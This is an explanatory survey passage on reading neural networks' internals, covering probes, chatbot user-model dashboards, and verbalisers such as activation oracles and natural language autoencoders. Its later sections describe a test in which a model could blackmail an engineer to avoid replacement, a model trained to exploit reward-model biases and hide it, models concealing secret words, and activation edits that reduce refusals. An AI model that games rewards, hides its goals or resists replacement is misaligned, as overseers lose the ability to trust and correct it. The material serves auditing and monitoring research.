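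Even when a probe finds something that affects a model's behaviour, much of what it responds to may be irrelevant to that behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for whether the language model Gemma 2 was processing a true or a false statement. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, and ranked these features once by how strongly the probe's weights lined up with them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

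They then removed features and counted how many of the model's true-or-false answers changed. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13 to 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6 percent, and removing random features changed 1 percent. The probe-only features had the largest effect on the probe's output, so a probe's output can change sharply while the model's behaviour changes little.

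"Believed" is a stronger word than "used". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out four criteria, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** it is generally right about things the system is in a position to know.
- **Coherence:** it fits with the system's other representations, so that it doesn't place the same bowl in two locations.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
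- **Use:** it influences what the system does.

Othello-GPT's board does well on accuracy and use, and Chawla and colleagues' results suggest some uniformity across games. The object names in Jiang and colleagues' study meet the first criterion but mostly fail the last. Lu and colleagues' panel is accurate in a narrow setting, and nobody has tested it on the other criteria.

A system's mistakes best reveal whether a probe tracks the system's belief or what is really there. Engineers usually label training images with their actual contents, so the probe learns to detect those contents whether or not the network acts on them. When the system is right, its belief matches the truth, and the probe's accuracy can't show which of the two it tracks. Suppose the warehouse robot fails to brake for a crouching worker but the probe reports "person". The probe has found a trace of the worker in the activations,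 but the robot isn't acting on it, and a screen that read "robot sees person" would reassure the operator while the worker was in danger.

Editing the Othello network's activations to represent a disc that isn't there makes the network predict moves as if the disc were there. This induced mistake is good evidence for calling the network's representation of the board a belief. For the warehouse robot, comparable evidence would be a probe that matched the robot's behaviour when the robot was wrong, together with shifts along the probe's direction that made the robot brake for an empty aisle. Without such evidence, "person detectable in activations" would be a more accurate label. The probe could still be useful for stopping a robot that keeps going while its activations contain signs of a person.

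### Speed, drag and other things that are hard to see

Some facts are hard to decode from any layer. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) probed three latent world models, which predict the future as activations instead of as pictures, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. They measured each probe's error as a percentage of the error with shuffled labels. The error was mostly between 0 and 7 percent for positions and angles, but it was between 3 and 22 percent for velocities. Velocity error was clearly higher when the models learned from images than when they received the exact state.

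A single image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so a network has to work out speed by comparing images. When the researchers cut two of the models from three frames to one, the velocity error rose to about 130 percent. When they supplied the true velocities instead, the agreement between one model's ten-step predictions and what followed rose from 30 to 81 percent. In the warehouse, a probe-based display might therefore show an operator the worker in the right place but with an unreliable speed arrow, and speed determines whether the paths will cross.

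Other properties never appear in a single image. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a simulated robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. Stiffness could not be decoded from models that only received touch data, but it could be decoded, with an *R*² of 0.43 to 0.50, from models trained to predict touch. What a network represents seems to depend more on what it has to predict than on what its sensors record.

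In most of the recordings, linear probes could barely recover drag, scoring about 0.12 where a network trained directly on the same data scored 0.41. Yet the glide distances the model forecast for released objects fell with drag at almost exactly the right rate. The researchers then trained another model so that probes could recover drag almost perfectly, but it forecast that objects would glide *further* when drag was higher. Probe results are therefore poor evidence that a network ignores a property or that it uses the property correctly.

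Probes of the current scene can also miss bad forecasting. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise to the forecasts of a perfect simulator. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, while the controller that relied on the forecasts did worse and worse. Good performance can also hide bad forecasting. Two of the three models they studied scored highly on tasks despite inaccurate internal forecasts, apparently because other parts of the system compensated.

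This matters when the operator needs to predict what comes next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that probes of robot models have so far decoded the present state. It proposes testing whether activations, combined with a planned movement, can predict the resulting state. For the warehouse robot, a present-state probe might show that a person is three metres ahead, while a probe of the proposed kind would estimate how close the robot will come to that person if it carries out its plan.

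## What can a dashboard show about a chatbot's model of its user and itself?

A chatbot's environment is the text of a conversation, and the most important thing behind that text is usually the user. Probes can recover facts about the user from the chatbot's activations, much as they recover the discs on an Othello board. Several research groups have displayed the results on a screen beside the chat.

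### The case for a dashboard

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) proposed a dashboard showing a chatbot's model of its user and itself in *The System Model and the User Model*, which they called a speculative essay. They developed the argument in *Dashboards for AI* (2025), an article in the National Academy of Engineering's publication *The Bridge*. They argue that chatbots should have instruments, just as cars have fuel gauges and ovens have thermometers.

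The argument depends on the premise that neural networks learn interpretable models of parts of the world, even when engineers don't build such models in. Viégas and Wattenberg call this premise controversial and accept that the opposite view, that a language model is a haphazard collection of statistics, is plausible. They reject that view mainly because researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. Published results probably overstate how common such representations are, since researchers seldom publish searches that found nothing, but Othello-GPT's editable board is a strong example in the premise's favour.

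They also argue that a partial readout is enough. A network may combine interpretable models with memorised statistics that nobody can interpret, but displaying a few important dimensions could still help, just as a driver can use a fuel gauge without understanding the engine. However, the designer of a chatbot's gauge first has to show that the displayed quantity affects the answers, whereas engineers already know that a car stops without fuel.

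The most useful information to display depends on the application. A coding assistant might show its estimate of the programmer's experience. But every chatbot has a user and is itself a system, so Viégas and Wattenberg expect two models to matter in almost every application. The user model is what the network represents about the person, such as their gender or whether they are being rude. The system model is what the network represents about itself, such as whether it is producing fiction or fact. They would highlight a negative judgement of the user the way a car highlights low fuel, and suggest drawing attention to sudden changes.

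Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute for a dashboard, because the chatbot may be unable or unwilling to describe its internal state. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which leading models changed their behaviour based on who they inferred the user was, but rarely mentioned doing so.

### How TalkTuner works

Yida Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built a working prototype called TalkTuner, with Viégas and Wattenberg as advisers. It runs on Llama 2 Chat, an open model from Meta whose activations anyone can read. The project's web page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, outlines the method:

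1. The researchers generated synthetic conversations in which each simulated user belonged to a known category, such as "older adult".
2. They fitted linear probes to the model's activations to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.
3. After each turn of a real chat, TalkTuner runs the probes again and updates a panel showing how confident they are in each category.
4. The user can raise or lower a category and ask for a new answer to the same message.

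For step 4, TalkTuner shifts the activations along the direction for the chosen category. As the researchers increased the shift towards "upper class", the model recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

The researchers trained a second set of probes to control the answers, because the probes that read the categories most accurately were not the best at control. The number on the panel and the slider beside it therefore use different directions in the activations. This makes a panel reading of "upper class" weaker evidence that the answer depends on that number, although the slider experiments show that the model uses some representation of class.

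### One question, two answers

The idea for the project came from a conversation in Portuguese, which often requires speakers to choose a gender for the person they address. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) reports that Viégas asked ChatGPT in 2023 what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to addressing her as a woman.

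A dashboard might have shown "male" before the suit was mentioned and "female" after the dress was. But we can't tell from the conversation alone whether an internal representation of gender caused the switch. The word "dress" in the second message could have led directly to feminine grammar, without any lasting representation of the user.

TalkTuner's controls allow a cleaner test, because the text stays the same and only the activations change. Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes a demonstration in which a student asked about transport from Boston to Hawaii:

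- With socioeconomic status turned up, the model offered both direct and indirect flights.
- With it turned down, the model answered, falsely, that there were no direct flights.

A real user would see only one of these answers and have no reason to suspect that an inference about their income had affected it. A single pair of answers is weak evidence, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, but the steady rise in apartment and car prices makes chance a less likely explanation.

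### What TalkTuner's users thought

Yida Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with 19 people, whom Weaver describes as students, and interviewed them afterwards. Eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it again. Eight were surprised that the chatbot had a model of them or that the model was so accurate, and seven said explicitly that the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent.

After six turns, the probes were right about participants' age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. That may be no better than a fixed guess. If every participant was an adult at college, a program that always guessed "adult" and "college-educated" and got half the genders right would average 83 percent. But the probes' accuracy improved as the conversations went on, which a fixed guess could not do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a separate project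 on a small Llama model, the age category that probes detected usually changed to match the new user within about one turn when a different person took over the chat.

Accuracy about the user is also the wrong test for a display meant to show what the *model* represents. If the model mistook a woman for a man, a display that accurately showed the model's guess of "male" would count as an error in the study.

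Participants' trust in the chatbot depended on how accurate the user model seemed. The dashboard also helped them find stereotyped behaviour, such as shorter and less detailed answers for women than for men. This often reduced their trust, which is a success for designers who want trust to match reliability.

Some participants found the dashboard uncomfortable. One pointed out that a person with little money might not like having to set their own status to "low". Others felt watched, according to Weaver. But one participant said that if the user model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able ...". The dashboard offered only two genders. The researchers had removed a non-binary category because the synthetic conversations and the probes conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

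### Learning from real conversations

Weaver reports that researchers who saw TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop at Harvard worried that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight, and that they called for studies based on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues ran such a study on about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts. They asked three open models multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes such as income, emotional state and intent, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer. Their labels therefore describe what the model infers about the user, which may be wrong.

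For comparison, they trained other probes on prompts that began with an artificial cue about the user. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that here counts rare categories as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Trained and tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on natural conversations | Trained and tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
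| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

A dashboard trained on cues could therefore look nearly perfect in the laboratory and fail in use. The probes in the last column have an advantage, because they were trained on the same kind of label that the test used. TalkTuner's synthetic conversations were also richer than a single cue, so its probes may not degrade as much.

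Holmov and colleagues then compressed the activations **h** into 128 numbers, **v** = **Ah**. To train the compression, they added **Bv** to the activations of a second copy of the model that had not received the conversation, and adjusted **A** and **B** until this copy gave nearly the same answers about the user as the first. These numbers therefore have to carry information that the model can use as well as information that a probe can read.

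Editing this list changed the chosen attribute in 78 percent of Llama's answers, compared with 21 percent for similar edits to the full activations and 13 percent for random edits. But the other attributes also flipped 37 percent of the time on average. A person who used such a control to correct the model's estimate of their gender might unknowingly change its estimate of their income or education.

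The average user representation in each model decoded as a man who was European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, though only "benign" had high confidence. The average partly reflects who was in the dataset. A dashboard could still display something like it at the start of a chat, when the model has almost no evidence about the user, so it would need to distinguish defaults from inferences.

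### Gauges for the chatbot's own behaviour

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab examined the system model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. About half could see a chart of traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), calculated from the model's activations. Participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits, expecting more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the chart showed.

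Participants who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their instructions no more often than those who didn't see it, produced similar chatbots and were no more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. They also reported more trust in the chatbot, 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7. Higher trust without better understanding would be worrying, but the evidence for it is thin because this was the only significant difference among ten survey comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about 40 percent of the time.

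The second study, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, updated the chart during the chat. For each of six traits, the researchers averaged the activations for responses that expressed the trait, subtracted the average for responses that expressed its opposite, and called the difference **v**. The score after each user message is

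*s* = (**a** · **v**)/‖**v**‖²

where **a** holds the activations at the message's last token. If **v** is (2, 1) and **a** is (2, −1.5), the score is (4 − 1.5)/5 = 0.5. The score is ready before the chatbot starts its reply. After each message, the interface also highlights the trait that changed most since the previous one and plots that trait's history.

The 246 participants first chatted with a bot for ten minutes without any chart. For a second chat, the researchers randomly assigned them to no chart, a fixed chart based on the bot's instructions, or the live chart. Participants then rated the bot's traits, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average scores over the chat. Both charts reduced the error, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the live chart did better than the fixed one by a similar amount. The charts also reduced participants' overconfidence in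 their ability to predict the bot.

This result is better than the one in 2025, but the researchers took the correct answers from the same scores that the charts displayed. Participants could have reduced their error by remembering the charts, without understanding the bot any better. Comparing their answers with independent ratings of the transcripts would have been a harder test.

The researchers did check the scores separately by instructing the model to express each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores tracked the level closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.90 for every trait. They may be less sensitive to changes the model isn't instructed to make. In simulated chats with the standard assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, on a scale where 1 is about the strongest expression the researchers could produce. Messages designed to draw out sycophancy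 raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. These results don't show whether the sycophancy messages barely affected the model or the score missed most of their effect, which a user worried about flattery would need to know.

### Private inferences, malicious users and misleading gauges

Viégas and Wattenberg accept that some accurate information could hurt users. A programmer might feel insulted by a low estimate of their skill, and automated guesses about gender cause many problems. They suggest asking whether each feature is true, necessary and kind. This is a sensible way to choose what to display, but an inference left off the dashboard can still affect the chatbot's answers.

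Privacy depends on who else can read the panel. Weaver quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's example of a car dealer's chatbot that makes a firm estimate of how much a buyer will pay. Seeing that estimate would usefully warn the buyer, but it would also help the dealer bargain if the dealer saw it. Holmov and colleagues likewise warn that others could use their method to profile people.

A readout might also help someone make a chatbot produce harmful text by showing which messages bring it closer to doing so. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that a speedometer may tempt people to find out how fast a car can go, but it is still worth having. The comparison applies better to displaying a model's representations than to letting users change them. Holmov and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the intent it attributes to the user, and that editing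 this representation made refusals less common. A public dashboard could display the inferred intent without letting users change it.

The last objection is that a system might learn to distort the readout, or trick its user into revealing what it shows. Viégas and Wattenberg call for more research on this, but they see the readout as a safeguard because it gives people information that the system may not have. They suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. This norm would not help if developers used the readout as a training target, because training could then favour models that score well on it without behaving better.

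### Sliders, settings and products

Some prototypes let people set their preferences directly. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 people an ordinary chatbot and three versions that steered the model's activations, for example towards budget or luxury recommendations. One had a slider, one first asked users to choose between sample answers, and one adjusted itself based on their messages and displayed the current setting, such as "40% budget". Every participant liked one of the steered versions best, with six choosing the slider and five the self-adjusting version.

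The displayed percentage showed the strength of the steering, not what the model had inferred, so it was accurate by design, but it could still be wrong about the person. One participant felt judged when the chatbot seemed to attribute to them a preference they didn't have, and two others wanted to edit what it had learned.

No widely used chatbot appears to show a live readout of its user model or its system model. Karny and colleagues (2026) describe common chat interfaces as showing only the model's outputs. The replica of ChatGPT's settings in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) has one switch for memory and another for sharing content for training. Neither switch shows what the model infers during the current chat, and turning off memory would not prevent those inferences.

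Zittrain has suggested that users could ask or demand that companies disclose what their models "believe" about them and allow corrections. Outsiders can't add these features to a closed model because they can't access its activations, so the prototypes that read or steer activations all run on open models. The companies do have that access, and a linear probe takes very little compute to run.

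## Can a model's internal state be translated into words?

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, so a probe for people in the aisle would not reveal that a robot had mistaken a wet patch of floor for a hole. Free-text descriptions could remove this limit. Several groups now train verbalisers, language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in words.

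Translating a model's internal state into words is especially useful when researchers don't know what to look for. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran a verbaliser over one such message, and the descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A probe for "the user's first language is Russian" might have revealed the same thing, but nobody had a reason to build one.

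### Asking questions about activations

The simplest verbalisers need no special training. Researchers take an activation from a model, insert it into the prompt of a second copy of that model where a word would normally go, and let the copy complete the text. Verbalisers trained for the task work much better. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, a task in which a model receives activations and has to answer a question about them in ordinary language.

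Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this task on a wider range of questions. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that researchers want to read. Its prompt contains a layer number, a row of placeholder symbols and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add one of the target's activation lists to the oracle's own:

**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ **v**/‖**v**‖

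Here **h** comes from the oracle, **v** from the target, and the bars stand for length. If **h** is (3, 4), with length 5, and **v** is (0, 20), the result is (3, 9). The rescaling keeps the direction of **v** but prevents a very long **v** from outweighing **h**.

Training requires correct answers, and nobody knows the correct description of an activation. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ask about things they already know from the text that produced it:

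- **Instructions.** A chatbot receives an instruction to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's. The oracle has to describe the assistant's tone, and the instruction supplies the answer.
- **Labelled datasets.** The target reads a film review that people have already marked as positive or negative, and the oracle has to say which it is.
- **Neighbouring text.** The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. Any document can supply these answers, so the data is practically unlimited.

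Training a small model on about a million such examples took ten hours on one high-end chip. Since the answers all come from known text, success on similar questions would show little about hidden knowledge. The more interesting test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. Although the oracle had never received activations from these models before, it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method based on a model's internals.

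### From activation to text and back

Oracles still depend on questions that researchers can label. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, which avoids labels by checking whether a description of an activation contains enough information to rebuild that activation.

The autoencoder has two language models. The verbaliser receives an activation list **h** from one layer of the target and writes a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and produces a new list, **ĥ**. Training adjusts both models to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖², the squared distance between the two lists.

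Both models start as copies of the target, but a plain copy has never received an activation in place of a word, and its first descriptions are nonsense. Training therefore has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** Another Claude model reads passages that break off at a random point and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" there. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
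2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation list and earns a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Suppose **h** is (0.6, 0.8). A description that the reconstructor turns into (0.5, 0.8) has a squared error of 0.01, and one that it turns into (0.8, 0.6) has an error of 0.08, so training makes descriptions like the first more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbaliser's latest descriptions.

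The researchers measure progress by the share of variance explained, calculated the same way as *R*² for probes. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. Even then, the typical error is 45 to 63 percent of the activations' normal spread, so the descriptions leave out or distort a good deal.

The loss does not require readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial style also helps keep the text readable. To test whether the two models had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary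 meaning of the words.

### A rhyme about a rabbit

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". They then ran the verbaliser on the model's activations from the line break, when it had not yet started writing the second line. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had already planned the rhyme.

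The description alone is weak evidence, because anyone who read about a carrot and needed a rhyme for "grab it" might think of a rabbit. The researchers therefore tested it by changing the activations:

1. They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. They ran the original and the edited description through the reconstructor and subtracted the first result from the second.
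3. They added this difference, suitably scaled, to the target's activations at the line break and let the model finish the couplet.

With a strong enough shift, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One new line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the other completions were barely coherent. The planned rhyme may have been spread across several layers or positions, or the reconstructor may have captured it badly.

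This is reasonable evidence that the activations at the line break influence the rhyme. But the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the shift may simply have made the model more likely to write about mice, whether or not it had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 was told to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the resulting shift, odd numbers became more common than they did with a random shift. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making the model more likely to repeat a word from the edit. The behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate on the public version of the model.

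### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If someone replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, so a false claim could score as well as a true one.

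Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstruction score favours true claims by deleting claims from descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score favours truth to some extent. But the effect was noisy, and false claims helped more when they were related to the topic. The researchers could test only claims about the input text, because they had no way to check a claim such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news". The share of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

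*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that better reconstruction can even make descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested them repeatedly during training. All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book had been written. One likely reason is that the verbaliser has limited space and gradually fills it with whatever best helps the reconstructor, such as details of the surrounding text.

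### Do models represent that they are being tested?

Anthropic has used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, because the model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal it. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced, but didn't. Although its reasoning in one run never mentioned a test, the verbaliser's output included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

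Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. The figure was 16 percent on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested there. In real Claude.ai conversations, it was under 1 percent.

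To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each run, verbalised the activations at each one and had another language model check the descriptions for references to a test. One such reference flagged the whole run, so even rare mistakes could inflate the figures. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test by accident, and these accidents were independent, about 5 percent of runs would be wrongly flagged. The very low rate in real conversations makes such random errors an unlikely explanation for the 26 percent, but those conversations also give the verbaliser fewer cues for guessing that the text comes from a test.

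Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three changes that should raise or lower such a belief, and checked whether the measurements followed:

- **Tests against real use.** More than 5 percent of runs showed signs of awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
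- **Shifted activations.** The researchers compared activations for a prompt that announced a test with those for a similar prompt that didn't. Shifting the model's activations towards the first kind increased the signs of awareness, and shifting them away reduced the signs.
- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote test questions to resemble ordinary requests, turning an exam question in chemistry, for instance, into a message from someone working in a lab. The signs of awareness fell or stayed level in all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

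These results show that the verbaliser picks up something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld object that this does not have to be a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. One description that counted as a sign of awareness only noted that the text matched the SWE-bench format. The second check is also partly circular. The researchers added the "test" direction at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the check shows that the verbaliser can detect this direction when it is present but does not show that its unprompted mentions of tests are correct.

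The percentages are most useful for comparing tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that a score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20 percent of the time. In the blackmail test, the method detected suspicion in fewer runs than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the 50 tokens often didn't include the short passage where the model mentioned it.

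Researchers can get closer to a known answer with a model organism, a model that they deliberately give the trait they want to study. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to ask whether such a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The paper tests both orders of the two options, since an oracle may favour whichever comes last.

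### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the study listed a preference for chocolate. An AI agent acting as the auditor succeeded if it discovered that the target's odd habits all came from its knowledge of these biases.

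Without access to the training data, auditors that could read the descriptions won 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors that couldn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the target to show one of its habits, ran the verbaliser over the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases" in the descriptions.

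This is a large relative improvement, but an audit still failed at least 85 percent of the time. If each audit had a 13 percent chance of success, a company that ran ten independent audits would have about a 75 percent chance of at least one success, but it would then have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. The result also depended on choosing a good layer. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through the target often mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. The researchers chose an earlier layer because previous work had found the relevant information there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that guidance.

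### Inventions, false confidence and blind spots

Verbalisers often invent details. The description of the carrot couplet included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often correct when they described the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and confirming anything important by another method.

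Directly rewarding accuracy helps with some of these errors. Bazzani and Mossing added a final phase of training in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and the claims became substantially more accurate. But when they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward also can't correct claims about the target's reasoning, because nobody knows which of those are true.

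The computation needed to generate descriptions limits how much of a system's work anyone can examine this way. At about 500 tokens per description, describing the activations at every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text. Averaging made it easier to detect that a model had fabricated a passage, because the signs were spread throughout it, but harder to recover a secret word, which showed up mostly at one point.

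Oracles also give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the secret-word game with 20 possible words to test whether an oracle's confidence predicts its accuracy. Their measures of confidence included asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, counting how often it gave its most common answer in 20 attempts, and calculating the probability it gave to each word on the list. The last three columns show how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50 percent by chance.

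| Target model | Right, free text | Right, chosen from list | Stated number | Agreement in 20 attempts | Probability on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle's stated confidence was useless, because it was almost always 100 while 22 percent of the answers were right. Repeating the question worked much better, and giving the oracle a list of possible answers worked best. But an auditor who can list the possible answers has much less reason to use free text, and one looking for an unknown goal can't make such a list.

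Training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations, to specialize it in that model, can also make it worse at finding what an auditor needs to find. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with models that were hiding one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding other words named it 71 percent of the time, and oracles trained on a model hiding the same word named it only 35 percent of the time.

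A probe could still recover the word from the specialist oracle's activations, and undoing part of the oracle's training in its middle layers made the correct answer more likely again. The oracle plausibly learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training but was hardly ever the answer to a question. The effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse all questions about their secret, and the study used only one small base model.

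Auditors may be able to avoid this blind spot by training the verbaliser on the original model and applying it to the suspect copy. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a copy with a secret word, then verbalised the difference. This revealed the word for most of the copies they tested.

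### Does a verbaliser read the model or guess from the text?

Activations contain a lot of information about the text that produced them. A verbaliser might reconstruct that text or its gist, and then write what a well-informed reader would guess from it. Its description would sound like a report on the model's internal state but would contain nothing that a person couldn't get from the transcript. Researchers call information "privileged" if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

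Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that earlier tests could not distinguish these possibilities. In one popular test, the target reads a text about a country, and the verbaliser has to name the country's currency from the activations. The researchers gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that received the text but no activations. With Llama 3.1, both this copy and a trained verbaliser got 64 percent right on average across six kinds of question. With Ministral, the copy got 68 percent right and the verbaliser 61 percent.

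They then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which were not in the verbalisers' training data. The verbalisers answered none of the questions about these people correctly. When the researchers instead trained only the verbaliser on the biographies, its answers matched them 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the question. The target had never been trained on the biographies, so the verbaliser was presenting information from its own training as if it came from the target.

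Karvonen and colleagues repeated the first of these tests with activation oracles and their own set of invented people, who had ordinary attributes such as a favourite food. Their oracles named the right attribute about 14 percent of the time on open models, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies, and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word games show more clearly that these methods recover some privileged information, because the word never appears in the text. In the tests by Torrielli and colleagues, a method that ignored the activations could therefore be right at most one time in 20, and all four oracles did far better. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions, even though the verbalisers were trained only on the original models.

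Bazzani and Mossing found a milder form of it in an ordinary model. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The model apparently represented things about the authors that it couldn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so a capable enough model could get the information without the activations.

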